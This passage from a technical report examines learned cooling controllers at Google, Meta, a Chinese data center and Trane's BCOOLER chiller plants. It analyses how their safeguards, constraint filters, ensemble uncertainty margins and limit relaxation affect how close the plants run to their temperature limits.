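A chart in PTQ shows a network's estimates of how a one-unit increase in the ratio of reactants would affect yield in the catalytic reactor. The average is −0.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9.6, so the estimated effect is often large and can be in either direction. A single fixed gain would hide this variation. But some of the spread may be the network's error, which the chart doesn't separate from real variation.

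The data are likely to be sparsest for the conditions the controller moves the plant toward. According to Big West's account, a network can't fully learn the relationships if operators have rarely changed the setpoints. If staff have always kept a plant well clear of a limit, it has few records of operation near that limit. A simulator built from design information, like the one at Yokkaichi, may do better there because the equations for heat and mass still hold outside the range of past operation, though the equipment may have fouled or worn since it was designed.

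Fixed rules around the controller reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. A rule can keep a valve between 20 and 60 percent open whatever the network calculates, but the resulting liquid level still depends on the feed, the heat and the weather. Alarms and trips have to handle what the rules don't prevent, as they do with ordinary predictive control.

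## Google's data centers: learned cooling inside operator-set boundaries

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which a data center has to remove continuously. In a typical large data center, chillers and cooling towers cool water, pumps send it to air handlers, and fans blow the cooled air into "cold aisles" in front of the servers. The air passes through the servers into "hot aisles" behind them and returns to the air handlers. Overheating slows or damages servers, so conventional controllers tend to keep the rooms cooler than necessary. A learned controller can save energy by reducing this extra cooling, much as in the refineries and chemical plants, though a mistake in a data center normally leads to lost computing time and damaged hardware rather than deaths.

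### From advice to direct control

Google (2016) announced that neural networks from DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool its data centers by up to 40 percent. The networks learned from past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead add 10 percent to the computing equipment's energy use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the system used these predictions to check that its recommendations would stay within operating limits. Operators then reviewed the recommendations and applied them by hand.

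The published evidence was a chart of a typical test day at one site, with the recommendations switched on and then off. Google also reported a 15 percent reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, which implies that cooling made up a little over a third of the overhead. Data Centre Magazine (2026) misreports this as a 15 percent improvement in PUE itself. That would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because a building's total energy use includes that of its servers.

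PUE is an imperfect target even when it is reported correctly. Servers have their own fans, which speed up in warm air, and PUE counts the fans' electricity as computing energy. Suppose the servers use 100 units of energy and the rest of the building uses 10. If a warmer room saves 1 unit of cooling but makes the server fans use 2 more, PUE falls from 1.10 to 1.09 while total energy use rises from 110 to 111. A controller that minimized PUE alone would choose the warmer room.

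The operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But applying the advice took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the program could do it without them. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centers. Every five minutes it goes through these steps:

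1. The data center sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in Google's cloud.
2. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints.
4. The data center's own control system checks the instructions against a separate set of constraints, then carries them out.

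Direct control removed the safeguard of having a person review every change. Reviewing one every five minutes would mean 288 reviews a day. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the Midwest, the system chose settings that the operators found counterintuitive but that, on closer scrutiny, were right for saving energy in those conditions. An operator who had to approve those settings might have refused, but would also have caught a real mistake before it took effect.

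### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that do the work the reviewing operator used to do.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Before an action | Discards actions in which the program has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Before an action | Checks actions in the cloud against the operators' limits, then again at the site |
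| Constant communication | All the time | Keeps the cloud program in contact with the plant |
| Continuous monitoring | All the time | Checks that the program is not violating the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | After a violation | Puts the system into a neutral state |
| Smooth transfer | During a failover | Prevents sudden changes to the plant |
| Backup rules | After the program exits | Run the cooling by conventional automation |
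| Human override | At any time | Lets an operator overrule the program or switch it off |

Most of these mechanisms enforce a limit or deal with the consequences of crossing one. Only uncertainty estimation can keep the plant some distance from a limit, because the program is likely to have little data from conditions near it. This effect should weaken as the program gathers data closer to the limit.

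The double check catches a corrupted command or a software fault in the cloud, but not a badly chosen limit that engineers entered in both places. Automatic failover starts when the program violates a constraint, and the backup rules then need time to bring the temperature down. Operators therefore have to set the constraint well short of the point where heat harms the servers. The protection depends heavily on where they set these limits.

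### A narrow operating range that Google planned to widen

Gamble and Gao report that the system's improvement over the historical baseline rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. The measure is kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal. A plant that needed 0.60 kilowatts per ton would need 0.53 after a 12 percent improvement and 0.42 after a 30 percent one.

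Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The seasons may also have contributed. The chart shows a trailing twelve-month average, but the program had been in direct control for less than a year, so the mix of warm and cold months in the average kept changing. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. Gamble and Gao don't say whether they compared each month with the same month in earlier years, which would have separated the effect of learning from that of the weather.

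Because the water was colder, this saving did not depend on running the servers warmer. Colder water also lets an air handler remove more heat if the load suddenly rises, so the change probably saved energy and added thermal margin.

Google had restricted the program to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao also wrote that Google would expand these boundaries as the technology matured, for greater savings, which is an unusually plain statement that a company intended to reduce its safety margin to save energy.

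The widening matters more if it goes past what operators already considered safe. Suppose they consider cooling water safe up to 20 °C but at first let the program choose only between 14 and 17 °C. Raising its ceiling to 19 °C would use up back-off that Google had added for a new, unproven controller. Raising it to 21 °C would be limit relaxation, because it would exceed the operators' original safe limit. The announcement does not distinguish between the two.

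Google does not appear to have published what happened to the boundaries afterward. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Google's data center cooling* (2018) noted that much of the data on the system had not been published. Google's current page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025 but does not mention the controller. PUE would not show what happened to the boundaries, since new buildings and better equipment also lower it. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the 40 percent figure from 2016 is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

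### Running close to the upper bounds

Another team at Google, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), worked on the server rooms. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, they state their goal as keeping temperature and air pressure close to their upper bounds, without exceeding them, while using as little power and water as possible.

The room in the study had dozens of air handlers, each with a fan and a water valve. Each handler's own PID controllers kept its outgoing air a fixed number of degrees warmer than its incoming water, which controlled the cold aisle only indirectly. Because the controllers worked independently, some handlers could run at full capacity while others did little, and another layer of software had to rebalance them.

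Coordinating fan speeds can by itself save energy without making the servers any warmer, because a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Two identical fans running at 100 and 60 percent speed use 1 + 0.216 = 1.216 times the full power of one fan. Running both at 80 percent moves the same total air and uses 2 × 0.512 = 1.024 times that power, which is 16 percent less.

The new controller began by varying the fans and valves at random for three hours, within ranges that past data suggested were safe. It also limited the size of each change, since large ones may wear out the hardware. From the results it fitted a linear model of the room. Every 30 seconds it then chose the settings that minimized the predicted sum of

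q·(x − x_sp)² + r·(u − u_min)²

over all the handlers and several steps ahead. Here x is a temperature or pressure, x_sp is its setpoint, u is a fan speed or valve opening, u_min is the lowest permitted value of u, and q and r are weights.

The hard limits in this calculation apply only to the fans and valves. The upper bound on temperature does not appear in it, so the distance from that bound depends on the setpoint people choose. The second term also pulls the temperature slightly above the setpoint. For a single handler in steady conditions, if one unit of u cools the air by b degrees, the sum is smallest when

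x − x_sp = (r/q)·(u − u_min)/b

The excess grows as the handler works harder, which happens when the servers are busiest. A large q keeps the excess small, and temperatures mostly stayed close to the setpoint in the tests.

Lazic and colleagues controlled the median reading of each group of neighboring sensors, so that one broken sensor would not distort the controller's input. But a median can miss a hot spot. Readings of 24, 24.5 and 27 °C have a median of 24.5 °C, so a setpoint near the upper bound needs an allowance for the hottest server in the group.

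### Coordination or less caution?

The new controller cost 6 percent less than the old controllers when it followed the old temperature rule with the same setpoints, and 9.3 percent less when it controlled the cold aisle directly. Lazic and colleagues credit the total saving to joint control of all the handlers and to running at slightly higher values.

The simplest reading is that coordination saved 6 points and less cautious setpoints saved the other 3.3, just over a third of the total. But the old rule fixes the air temperature at the handler rather than at the servers, so the cold aisle may have warmed somewhat even in the first comparison. The costs under different conditions, measured in units of the controller's objective rather than dollars, suggest that direct control also does more than permit a higher setpoint.

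| Water entering the handlers | Server load | Old controllers | New controller, old rule | New controller, direct cold-aisle control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 | 84.3 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | 85.8 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | 142.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | 144.6 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 | 110.2 |

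The last column is about a fifth lower than the one before it at light loads and about a tenth higher at heavy ones. If direct control had saved energy only by letting the whole room run warmer, the last column should be lower in every row. The pattern suggests that the old rule overcooled lightly loaded servers and cooled busy ones less than their temperature required. Direct control may have given the busiest servers more margin, and part of the 3.3 points probably came from sending cooling where the servers needed it. Lazic and colleagues do not publish the setpoints, which would show how much warmer the room became.

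The evidence is also thin. Each version of the new controller ran for about one day, while the old controllers' figures cover a week. Each one-day test produced thousands of readings from every air handler, but all under the same day's weather. One referee, in the reviews that the NIPS 2018 conference published with the paper, asked how difficult it would be to keep the water temperature consistent across the experiments for a fairer comparison.

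The table deals with part of this problem by sorting the data by water temperature and load. When its four conditions are weighted equally, the new controller with the old rule costs 16 percent less than the old controllers. The figure in the bottom row is 18 percent, so the mix of conditions explains little of the difference in cost. The comparison also leaves out every reading taken while temperature or pressure was away from its setpoint, which removes about a quarter of the data for the old rule and 14 percent for direct control. Leaving these readings out makes the cost comparison fairer, but a study of safety margins would need them.

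Later papers can overstate the saving. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits Lazic and colleagues with a 17.9 percent cost reduction. That figure matches the fall in the controller's objective from 142.2 to 116.7, but the dollar saving in the same comparison was 6 percent.

One of the team's side experiments bears on Google's plan to widen the boundaries of its other system. The team trained a second model on a week of ordinary operation, 56 times as much data as the three hours of deliberate variation. The controller using that model cost 7 percent more and held its setpoints less accurately, because the old controllers had varied conditions too little. The Big West refinery had the same problem, and it also applies to 80 million examples from inside a narrow operating range. A good safety record within that range is therefore a reason to widen it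 in small steps, but not to assume that the networks' predictions will hold outside it.

### Whether the 2018 system was reinforcement learning

Many accounts, including Data Centre Magazine's, describe Google's system as reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that it used RL rather than predictive control. The survey is not entirely consistent, since it also refers to "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centers when it introduces a successor for commercial buildings.

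Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe networks that predict the results of possible actions and a program that picks the best one, which is close to model-predictive control with a learned model. The two approaches overlap, though, and Lazic and colleagues call their method both model-predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning because the controller learns its model by trying out actions.

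How the program explores matters more for safety margins than what it is called. A program that deliberately tries unfamiliar actions may take the plant into conditions that nobody has tested. Google's system discards low-confidence actions, which makes that kind of exploration less likely.

### Meta: a fixed temperature range and less air

Public evidence from working data centers is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that this evidence has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms, and Uptime Institute warns that reported savings are not always comparable.

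Meta has been testing a learned controller since 2021. Most of its data centers cool servers with outside air, which must stay between 18 and 30 °C and between 13 and 80 percent relative humidity. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that, because these ranges were fixed, adjusting the airflow offered the largest remaining saving. A simple formula had previously set the airflow from a few measurements. The new controller trained in a simulator that also covered conditions missing from past data, and then set the airflow directly.

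In one pilot region, the supply fans' energy use fell by 20 percent on average and water use by 4 percent. By the cube rule, a 20 percent energy saving requires only about 7 percent less air. Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range, but it doesn't report how much closer they came to its limits. The surplus air had also provided slack against sudden rises in server load, much as extra amine may have done at Fadhili. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to more of its existing data centers.

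### A controller that pays for approaching the limit

The most detailed recent account is *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers a commercial data center in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a controller entirely on past operating records, without a simulator or live experiments. The controller sets the fan speeds and water valves of the air handlers in two server rooms, where the cold aisles must stay below 25 °C.

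Its reward subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, the valve openings and two temperature penalties. For a cold-aisle sensor reading T, the penalty is

β·ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

where β is a weight. Unlike the penalty with a free band from 20 to 26 °C described earlier, this one begins to rise well before the limit.

| Cold-aisle temperature | Penalty, in units of β | Price of a further degree, in units of β |
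|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 °C | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 25 °C | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 26 °C | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 28 °C | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose that each degree of warming saves an amount s. With one sensor, the best temperature is where s equals the price in the last column, which gives

T = 25 − ln(β/s − 1)

If s is a tenth of β, the controller settles at 22.8 °C and keeps a margin of 2.2 degrees. If s is half of β, it settles exactly at the limit, and if s is 0.8 of β, it settles at 26.4 °C. The formula thus penalizes a smaller margin, but the size of the margin still depends on β. Zhan and colleagues chose the weights so that each part of the reward was similar in size in past data, rather than by estimating what overheating would cost. On a small test system, multiplying β by 5 and by 10 changed the energy results by about 4 percent or less, and all versions stayed below the limit.

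The data center's operator let the controller run 4 air handlers in each room at first, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. The handlers' energy use relative to the servers' was 14 to 21 percent lower than with the ordinary PID controllers. In one room, it fell from about 4.4 percent of the servers' energy use to 3.4 percent when the learned controller ran all the handlers.

The controller mainly slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further. In a comparison of two 48-hour periods, the room used less fan energy and the cold aisle became slightly cooler, which moved the room further from its temperature limit. Some of the cooling work may have shifted to the chillers, and the 14 to 21 percent figure does not include their electricity. However, water pump speed and incoming water temperature stayed about the same after the controller took over, which suggests that any shift was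 small.

Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, this result is still consistent with up to 13 a year at 95 percent confidence. The PID controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C in a two-week comparison, so the results show no loss of compliance but cannot show an improvement.

Two other RL methods did worse in the same team's tests. On a test system with 22 servers and a stricter cold-aisle limit of 22 °C, they saved energy but let the temperature exceed the limit. The team compared the methods only on the test system because the commercial data center's operators would not tolerate such violations.

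This controller is conservative partly because its training penalizes actions that differ from those in the past data, which came from PID controllers that ran the rooms conservatively. When the team weakened this penalty, energy savings increased up to a point.

Retraining may also move the controller away from the original PID records without anyone intending it. Zhan and colleagues designed the system so that engineers can collect new data and retrain the controller every few months. After the first round, the new data would include the learned controller's own actions. If each version ran the room 0.3 degrees warmer than its training data, the room would be 1.5 degrees warmer after five rounds. The temperature penalty works against this kind of drift, and nothing in the 2024 results suggests that it occurred. To detect it, engineers would have to compare each new version with the original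 PID records as well as with the previous version.

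## Two commercial buildings: a learned chiller controller under 83 constraints

Google has published little about the limits its data-center program worked within, but a paper on a later project gives far more detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learned controller that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One test took place at a university, where a single plant cools several buildings, and the other in a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The two plants used 9 and 13 percent less energy than under their existing controllers. BCOOLER's core algorithm resembles the one in Google's data centers.

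### The plant and the objective

A chiller plant has two loops of water. The first carries chilled water to the air handlers, where it cools and dries the building's air. The chiller moves heat from this loop to the second, whose water flows to outdoor cooling towers and cools by evaporation. Large plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly to meet peak demand and partly as spares.

Trane's existing controller followed fixed rules. BCOOLER instead chose 12 values every five minutes, including the water temperature for each chiller (between 40 and 52 °F), the tower water temperature, and the number of towers and pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over those five minutes. The reward had no term for comfort, humidity, wear or spare capacity, so the engineers had to account for all of these with limits.

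The controller operates under 83 constraints. Of these, 59 apply to its own actions, and a program can check them exactly before it sends a command. The other 24 apply to sensor readings, such as a requirement that the water supplied to the building not exceed 45 °F at any time in the next 15 minutes. Whether an action meets such a limit depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, so the program has to predict the result. Luo and colleagues required the action constraints to hold always but tolerated a small amount of violation of the sensor constraints.

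### How BCOOLER picks an action

Ten neural networks make the predictions. Each takes 50 sensor readings and a proposed set of 12 actions, and estimates the energy use and the most extreme value of each limited reading over the next 15 minutes. All ten have the same design and learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. Every five minutes the program goes through these steps:

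1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of actions that satisfy the 59 action limits.
2. For each combination and each limited reading, it calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions.
3. It discards every combination for which μ + ασ exceeds the limit u. The team set α to 1.
4. It ranks the remaining combinations by predicted energy use, with a penalty where the networks disagree about the energy, and sends the best one to the plant.

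In 5 percent of decisions, or about 14 a day, the program instead explores by favoring actions whose energy use looks promising but uncertain. These actions must also pass the filter in step 3.

As with the filters described earlier, distance from a limit does not affect the ranking. Chillers generally need less energy to make warmer water, so any distance BCOOLER keeps from an active limit comes from the term ασ.

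### A margin that shrinks as the networks agree

With a limit of 45 °F and α = 1, the highest prediction that passes the filter is 45 − σ. The last column of the table assumes that the controller picks an action with this prediction, and that the true peaks follow a bell curve centered on it with a standard deviation of 0.8 °F.

| σ, the networks' disagreement (°F) | Highest prediction allowed (°F) | Chance that the true peak exceeds 45 °F |
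|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44.0 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 44.4 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 44.7 | 35% |
| 0 | 45.0 | 50% |

Disagreement between the networks tends to fall as data accumulate, and the team retrained them daily, so the margin tends to shrink. Part of this reduction is justified because more data usually make predictions more accurate. A refinery with steadier control can reduce its back-off for a similar reason. Exploration may shrink the margin faster. The program can try only actions that already pass the filter, but data from near the edge of the permitted region will tend to reduce σ there, which moves the edge outward. Luo and colleagues don't publish values of σ or the distances the plant kept from its limits, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

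σ measures how far the ten networks differ from one another, and they can all be wrong together. BCOOLER's team cite *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) for the idea of using several networks. But that paper recommends training each network to predict a variance as well as a mean. It warns that networks trained only to minimize squared error don't capture the uncertainty in a prediction, and it found that the spread among such networks is an inferior measure of it. BCOOLER trains its networks on squared error and uses that spread. In the table, the 0.8 °F of scatter in the true peaks would remain even if σ fell to zero.

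Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested a similar ensemble of ten networks on artificial data, where they knew the right answers. The spread of the networks' predictions understated how much those predictions would have changed with a fresh set of data. In a region where training had failed to recover the true curve, the predictions were close together but wrong. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating such estimates as a lower bound on the real uncertainty, which would make BCOOLER's σ a minimum for the margin.

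In a chiller plant, several problems could affect all ten networks at once. A faulty sensor corrupts the data that every network learns from. The team chose 50 inputs from the 176 available, so no network can respond to a condition that appears only in the other 126. And when a technician cleans or replaces a machine, all ten networks have been trained on data from before the change.

BCOOLER's early networks had another fault of this kind. The old controller had followed the same rules throughout the historical data, so many of its actions hardly varied. The networks learned to predict well from the sensor readings while often ignoring the proposed actions. If ten networks all ignore an action, their predictions will agree that it has no effect. The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effects with what cooling engineers expected from a few dozen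 known relationships. They fixed it by choosing the inputs more carefully and training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

### Why searching for the cheapest action finds errors

Even if the networks are accurate for a typical action, they may be less accurate for the one the program selects. Suppose that 1,000 of the candidates would really bring the supply water to 46 °F, that the predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, and that σ is 0.3. Such a candidate passes the filter only if its predicted temperature is 44.7 °F or less, which is at least 1.3 °F too low. About 5 of the 1,000 will pass. They would produce warmer water than the candidates that really meet the limit, so they are likely to use less energy and rank near the top. Similar actions tend to have similar errors, so in practice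 there may usually be no such candidates and occasionally a large group of them.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured this effect in simulations of a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. They learned a constraint from data and added a margin large enough to cover the model's error for about 90 percent of random inputs. In the worst run, the same margin covered the error for only 17 percent of the decisions an optimizer returned. Across the three simulations, 37 to 51 percent of the optimizer's decisions broke the true limit without the margin, and 35 to 49 percent did with it.

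In almost every run, the margin covered the optimizer's decisions less often than it covered other points equally close to the boundary, so nearness to the limit does not explain the loss of coverage. Coverage recovered when Thind and colleagues added a penalty that drew the optimizer away from the boundary.

BCOOLER is retrained daily, which gives it an advantage over these simulated systems, which kept the same learned constraint throughout. If its model wrongly predicts that an action will stay within limits and the water becomes too warm, that result enters the next day's training data. Retraining should therefore correct errors that show up in the sensor data, though only after the controller has acted on them.

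Engineers could also check the margin directly by comparing predictions with results for the actions the controller sent. Thind and colleagues do this in their experiments with 300 fresh decisions, and accept that a margin keeps the risk of violation below 12 percent only if no more than 19 of them break the limit. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 300 decisions in 25 hours, but in much the same weather, so a similar test in a building would need to cover a much longer period. Engineers could also stop the margin from vanishing when the networks agree by adding a fixed distance b, so that the filter requires μ + ασ + b ≤ u. With b = 0.5, the highest permitted prediction at σ = 0.3 would be 44.2 °F instead of 44.7 °F.

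### Writing down what the managers knew

Facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong with a situation. They had much more trouble listing every problem situation in advance, and they had never needed to express their limits as inequalities. Some limits were also complicated. For example, one temperature ceiling depended on six other quantities, some of them sensor readings and others values that the manager could change.

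The team considered penalizing violations instead, but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" from the building managers. A manager would have had to say how many extra kilowatt-hours the controller should use to avoid one degree of excess water temperature, and then do the same for flows, pressures and the rest of the 24 readings. Researchers working in simulation often avoid this question by trying different weights. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. Trial and error is much slower in a real building, where a fair test of one weight could take weeks.

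The team found that the first list of limits was too strict in places. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. At other times, engineers compared the two controllers' decisions and found that the old one was taking actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if the limits had allowed them. Luo and colleagues then worked with Trane to relax these limits, but they don't list which ones they changed or by how much.

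This is limit relaxation, but it did not necessarily move the plants closer to harm. If the old controller already operated beyond a newly written limit without trouble, the limit was stricter than the plant's normal practice. But the old controller may have exceeded the limit only briefly, whereas an optimizer will stay beyond it for as long as that saves energy. The extra time matters for slow damage, such as the corrosion of refinery pipes.

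The two methods of discovery also find only limits that are too tight. An overly strict limit leaves the program with no allowed action or reduces the savings, and both give engineers a reason to investigate. A limit that is too loose or missing increases the savings, so engineers would instead learn of it from a complaint, a damaged machine or a manager who noticed something odd. Over many rounds of adjustment, a team could therefore loosen its limits overall even if every change was reasonable.

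### Two thermometers that disagreed

Each chiller has a temperature sensor on its outgoing water and adjusts itself until the reading matches the setpoint. A separate sensor on the shared supply pipe shows whether the plant is meeting its 45 °F limit. At one point a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced a supply reading of 43 °F. To make the supply water as warm as the limit allowed, BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, and the supply sensor then read 45 °F.

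Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that the controller discovered. Whether it was one depends on which sensor was wrong.

| Source of the 2 °F difference | True water temperature at a setpoint of 45 °F | True water temperature at a setpoint of 47 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2 °F too high | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Each sensor is wrong by 1 °F | 44 °F | 46 °F |
| Supply sensor reads 2 °F too low | 45 °F | 47 °F |

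In the first case, the plant had been making water colder than required, and BCOOLER eliminated that waste. In the last case, the building received water 2 °F above the limit while the records showed full compliance. The networks learn to predict the supply reading, the filter compares that prediction with the limit, and the automatic shutoff checks the same reading for violations, so none of them would have revealed the problem. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so the building would likely have become humid and its occupants would have complained.

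A simpler controller that set the chiller to 45 °F would have met the limit in all three cases, but only by accident, and it would have used more energy than necessary in two of them. The disagreement between the sensors created a safety margin that nobody had planned or assigned a value to, and this margin protected the building against a fault in the supply sensor.

Luo and colleagues don't say which sensor was at fault. Elsewhere they show readings that jumped after the chiller sensors were recalibrated, so a chiller sensor fault is plausible here too. Engineers could often find out by running each chiller alone and comparing its sensor with the supply sensor. If only one chiller's reading differs from the supply reading, that chiller's sensor is probably wrong. If they all differ by the same amount, the supply sensor is more likely at fault.

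Even if the harmless explanation is right and the chiller sensor was wrong, correcting the sensor creates a risk. If a technician does so while the setpoint is still 47 °F, the chiller will start producing water that really is 47 °F. All ten networks learned from the old readings, so they may all predict for a while that this setpoint is safe. In this case, though, the supply sensor works, so the fallback described below can respond.

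### Limits on switching chillers on and off

Starting and stopping a chiller too often wears it out, but the reward accounts only for energy. The engineers therefore let chillers turn on and off at most once every two hours. This created a problem for networks that predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

Suppose two chillers can each provide 500 tons of cooling, and the building needs 480 tons now but will need 600 in an hour. Turning one chiller off may save energy, and the remaining one can meet the limits for the next 15 minutes. An hour later the plant is 100 tons short, and the two-hour rule, which protects the chiller, may prevent the second one from restarting for another hour, making it harder to keep the building within its limits.

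In the plant's records, two chillers used more energy than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling and less when it needed about 800, so changing the number of chillers with the load could save energy. Luo and colleagues did not let the networks make that decision. Engineers wrote rules for how many chillers to run, based on past data and on what they considered a safe number, and the networks chose the remaining settings. The learned part of BCOOLER therefore could not turn off a spare chiller to save energy, though a person could still deliberately reduce the spare capacity by changing the rules.

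### Returning to the old controller

Trane's rules ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations had no effect until an operator turned on a switch. Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. Either Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could also turn BCOOLER off if they disliked its recommendations. After any of these events, BCOOLER could not resume until Trane turned the switch back on by hand. The building management system also ran its own safety checks on each command and could change the command before it reached the equipment.

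This fallback is a program, which gives it an advantage over the one in many refineries, where operators have to take over a unit they have not run by hand for some time and may be out of practice. During the tests, the program also ran the plant every other day, so the staff would soon have noticed if it had stopped working. A permanent installation would lose that regular check, and the old rules might go unused for months while the plant and its sensors changed.

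The automatic return works only if the limit is on the list and the sensors read correctly. Like the failover in Google's data centers, it begins only after a violation, and Luo and colleagues do not report how much of a violation is tolerated.

### How far the savings came out of margin

Each test lasted about three months, as the weather cooled. BCOOLER and the old controller alternated daily. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the 9 percent saving came from the university and the 13 percent from the mixed-use building.

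The evidence for BCOOLER is better than most. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on tests of advanced heating and cooling control in real buildings and judged that 71 percent of the tests used methods that could give unreliable results. The remaining tests in commercial buildings reduced costs by an average of 13 percent, so BCOOLER's savings are ordinary in size. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported the costs of installing and running such systems or discussed the difficulties. For BCOOLER, those costs would include the many hours engineers and managers spent writing and correcting limits.

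Some of the savings clearly came from better coordination. The old controller used a fixed temperature for the water returning from the cooling towers. BCOOLER usually made the water colder, which took more power in the towers but saved even more in the chillers. This saving does not require warmer water or air in the building. The tower fans may wear a little faster, since they work harder.

Other savings probably did reduce the safety margin. When BCOOLER raised the supply water to the 45 °F limit, it removed whatever margin the old controller had kept. If the old controller had kept the water at 43 °F by mistake, the extra 2 °F of cooling was waste, but it also gave the building some reserve for a sudden crowd in the shopping center.

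The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the machines were then running near their maximum, which left the controller fewer choices. This is reassuring about safety, because most of the savings came when the plant had spare capacity and could recover from a mistake by increasing its cooling output. It doesn't show how much of the savings came from better coordination and how much from running with less margin, since spare capacity allows more of both.

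BCOOLER satisfied the limits on sensor readings at a rate comparable to the old controller's. But as the refinery arithmetic showed, two controllers can break a limit equally often while one runs much closer to it. Trane had also tuned the old controller before the tests, so the baseline excluded any slack that the tuning had removed.

Luo and colleagues published a chart of energy savings for each combination of outdoor temperature and load. With the records from the alternating days, they could make a similar chart of the plant's average distance from each of the 24 limits under each controller. It would show where BCOOLER moved the plant closer to a limit and where it saved energy without doing so.

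## Server rooms: raising temperatures toward the ASHRAE limits

A cooling controller works within temperature limits that people have chosen. For server rooms, people usually start from the guidance of ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating, refrigeration and air conditioning. Operators were raising room temperatures years before learned controllers took over any cooling. They first narrowed the safety margin to reduce electricity and building costs, and controllers installed later worked within the resulting limits.

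### Recommended and allowable temperatures

The fifth edition of the thermal guidelines from ASHRAE's Technical Committee 9.9, issued in 2021, gives an allowable range and a narrower recommended range for the air entering servers. According to an article in the trade publication DCD, written with two of the committee's subcommittee chairs, manufacturers test their equipment across the allowable range to confirm that it works, though it may need to manage its power and heat to protect itself. The recommended range takes account of reliability, noise and the extra power that servers draw in warm air, and it includes a buffer for short excursions, such as those after a cooling failure.

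The table combines figures from Electronics Cooling, ASHRAE Journal (2022) and Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2021).

| Equipment class | Recommended range | Highest allowable temperature | Buffer between the upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18–27 °C | 32 °C | 5 °C |
| A2 | 18–27 °C | 35 °C | 8 °C |
| A3 | 18–27 °C | 40 °C | 13 °C |
| A4 | 18–27 °C | 45 °C | 18 °C |
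| H1 (dense, air-cooled) | 18–22 °C | 25 °C | 3 °C |

Chips in H1 equipment have maximum temperatures similar to those in other servers, but they need cooler air because they are closer together and give off more heat. H1 has the smallest buffer in the table, and a dense room also warms fastest when cooling fails.

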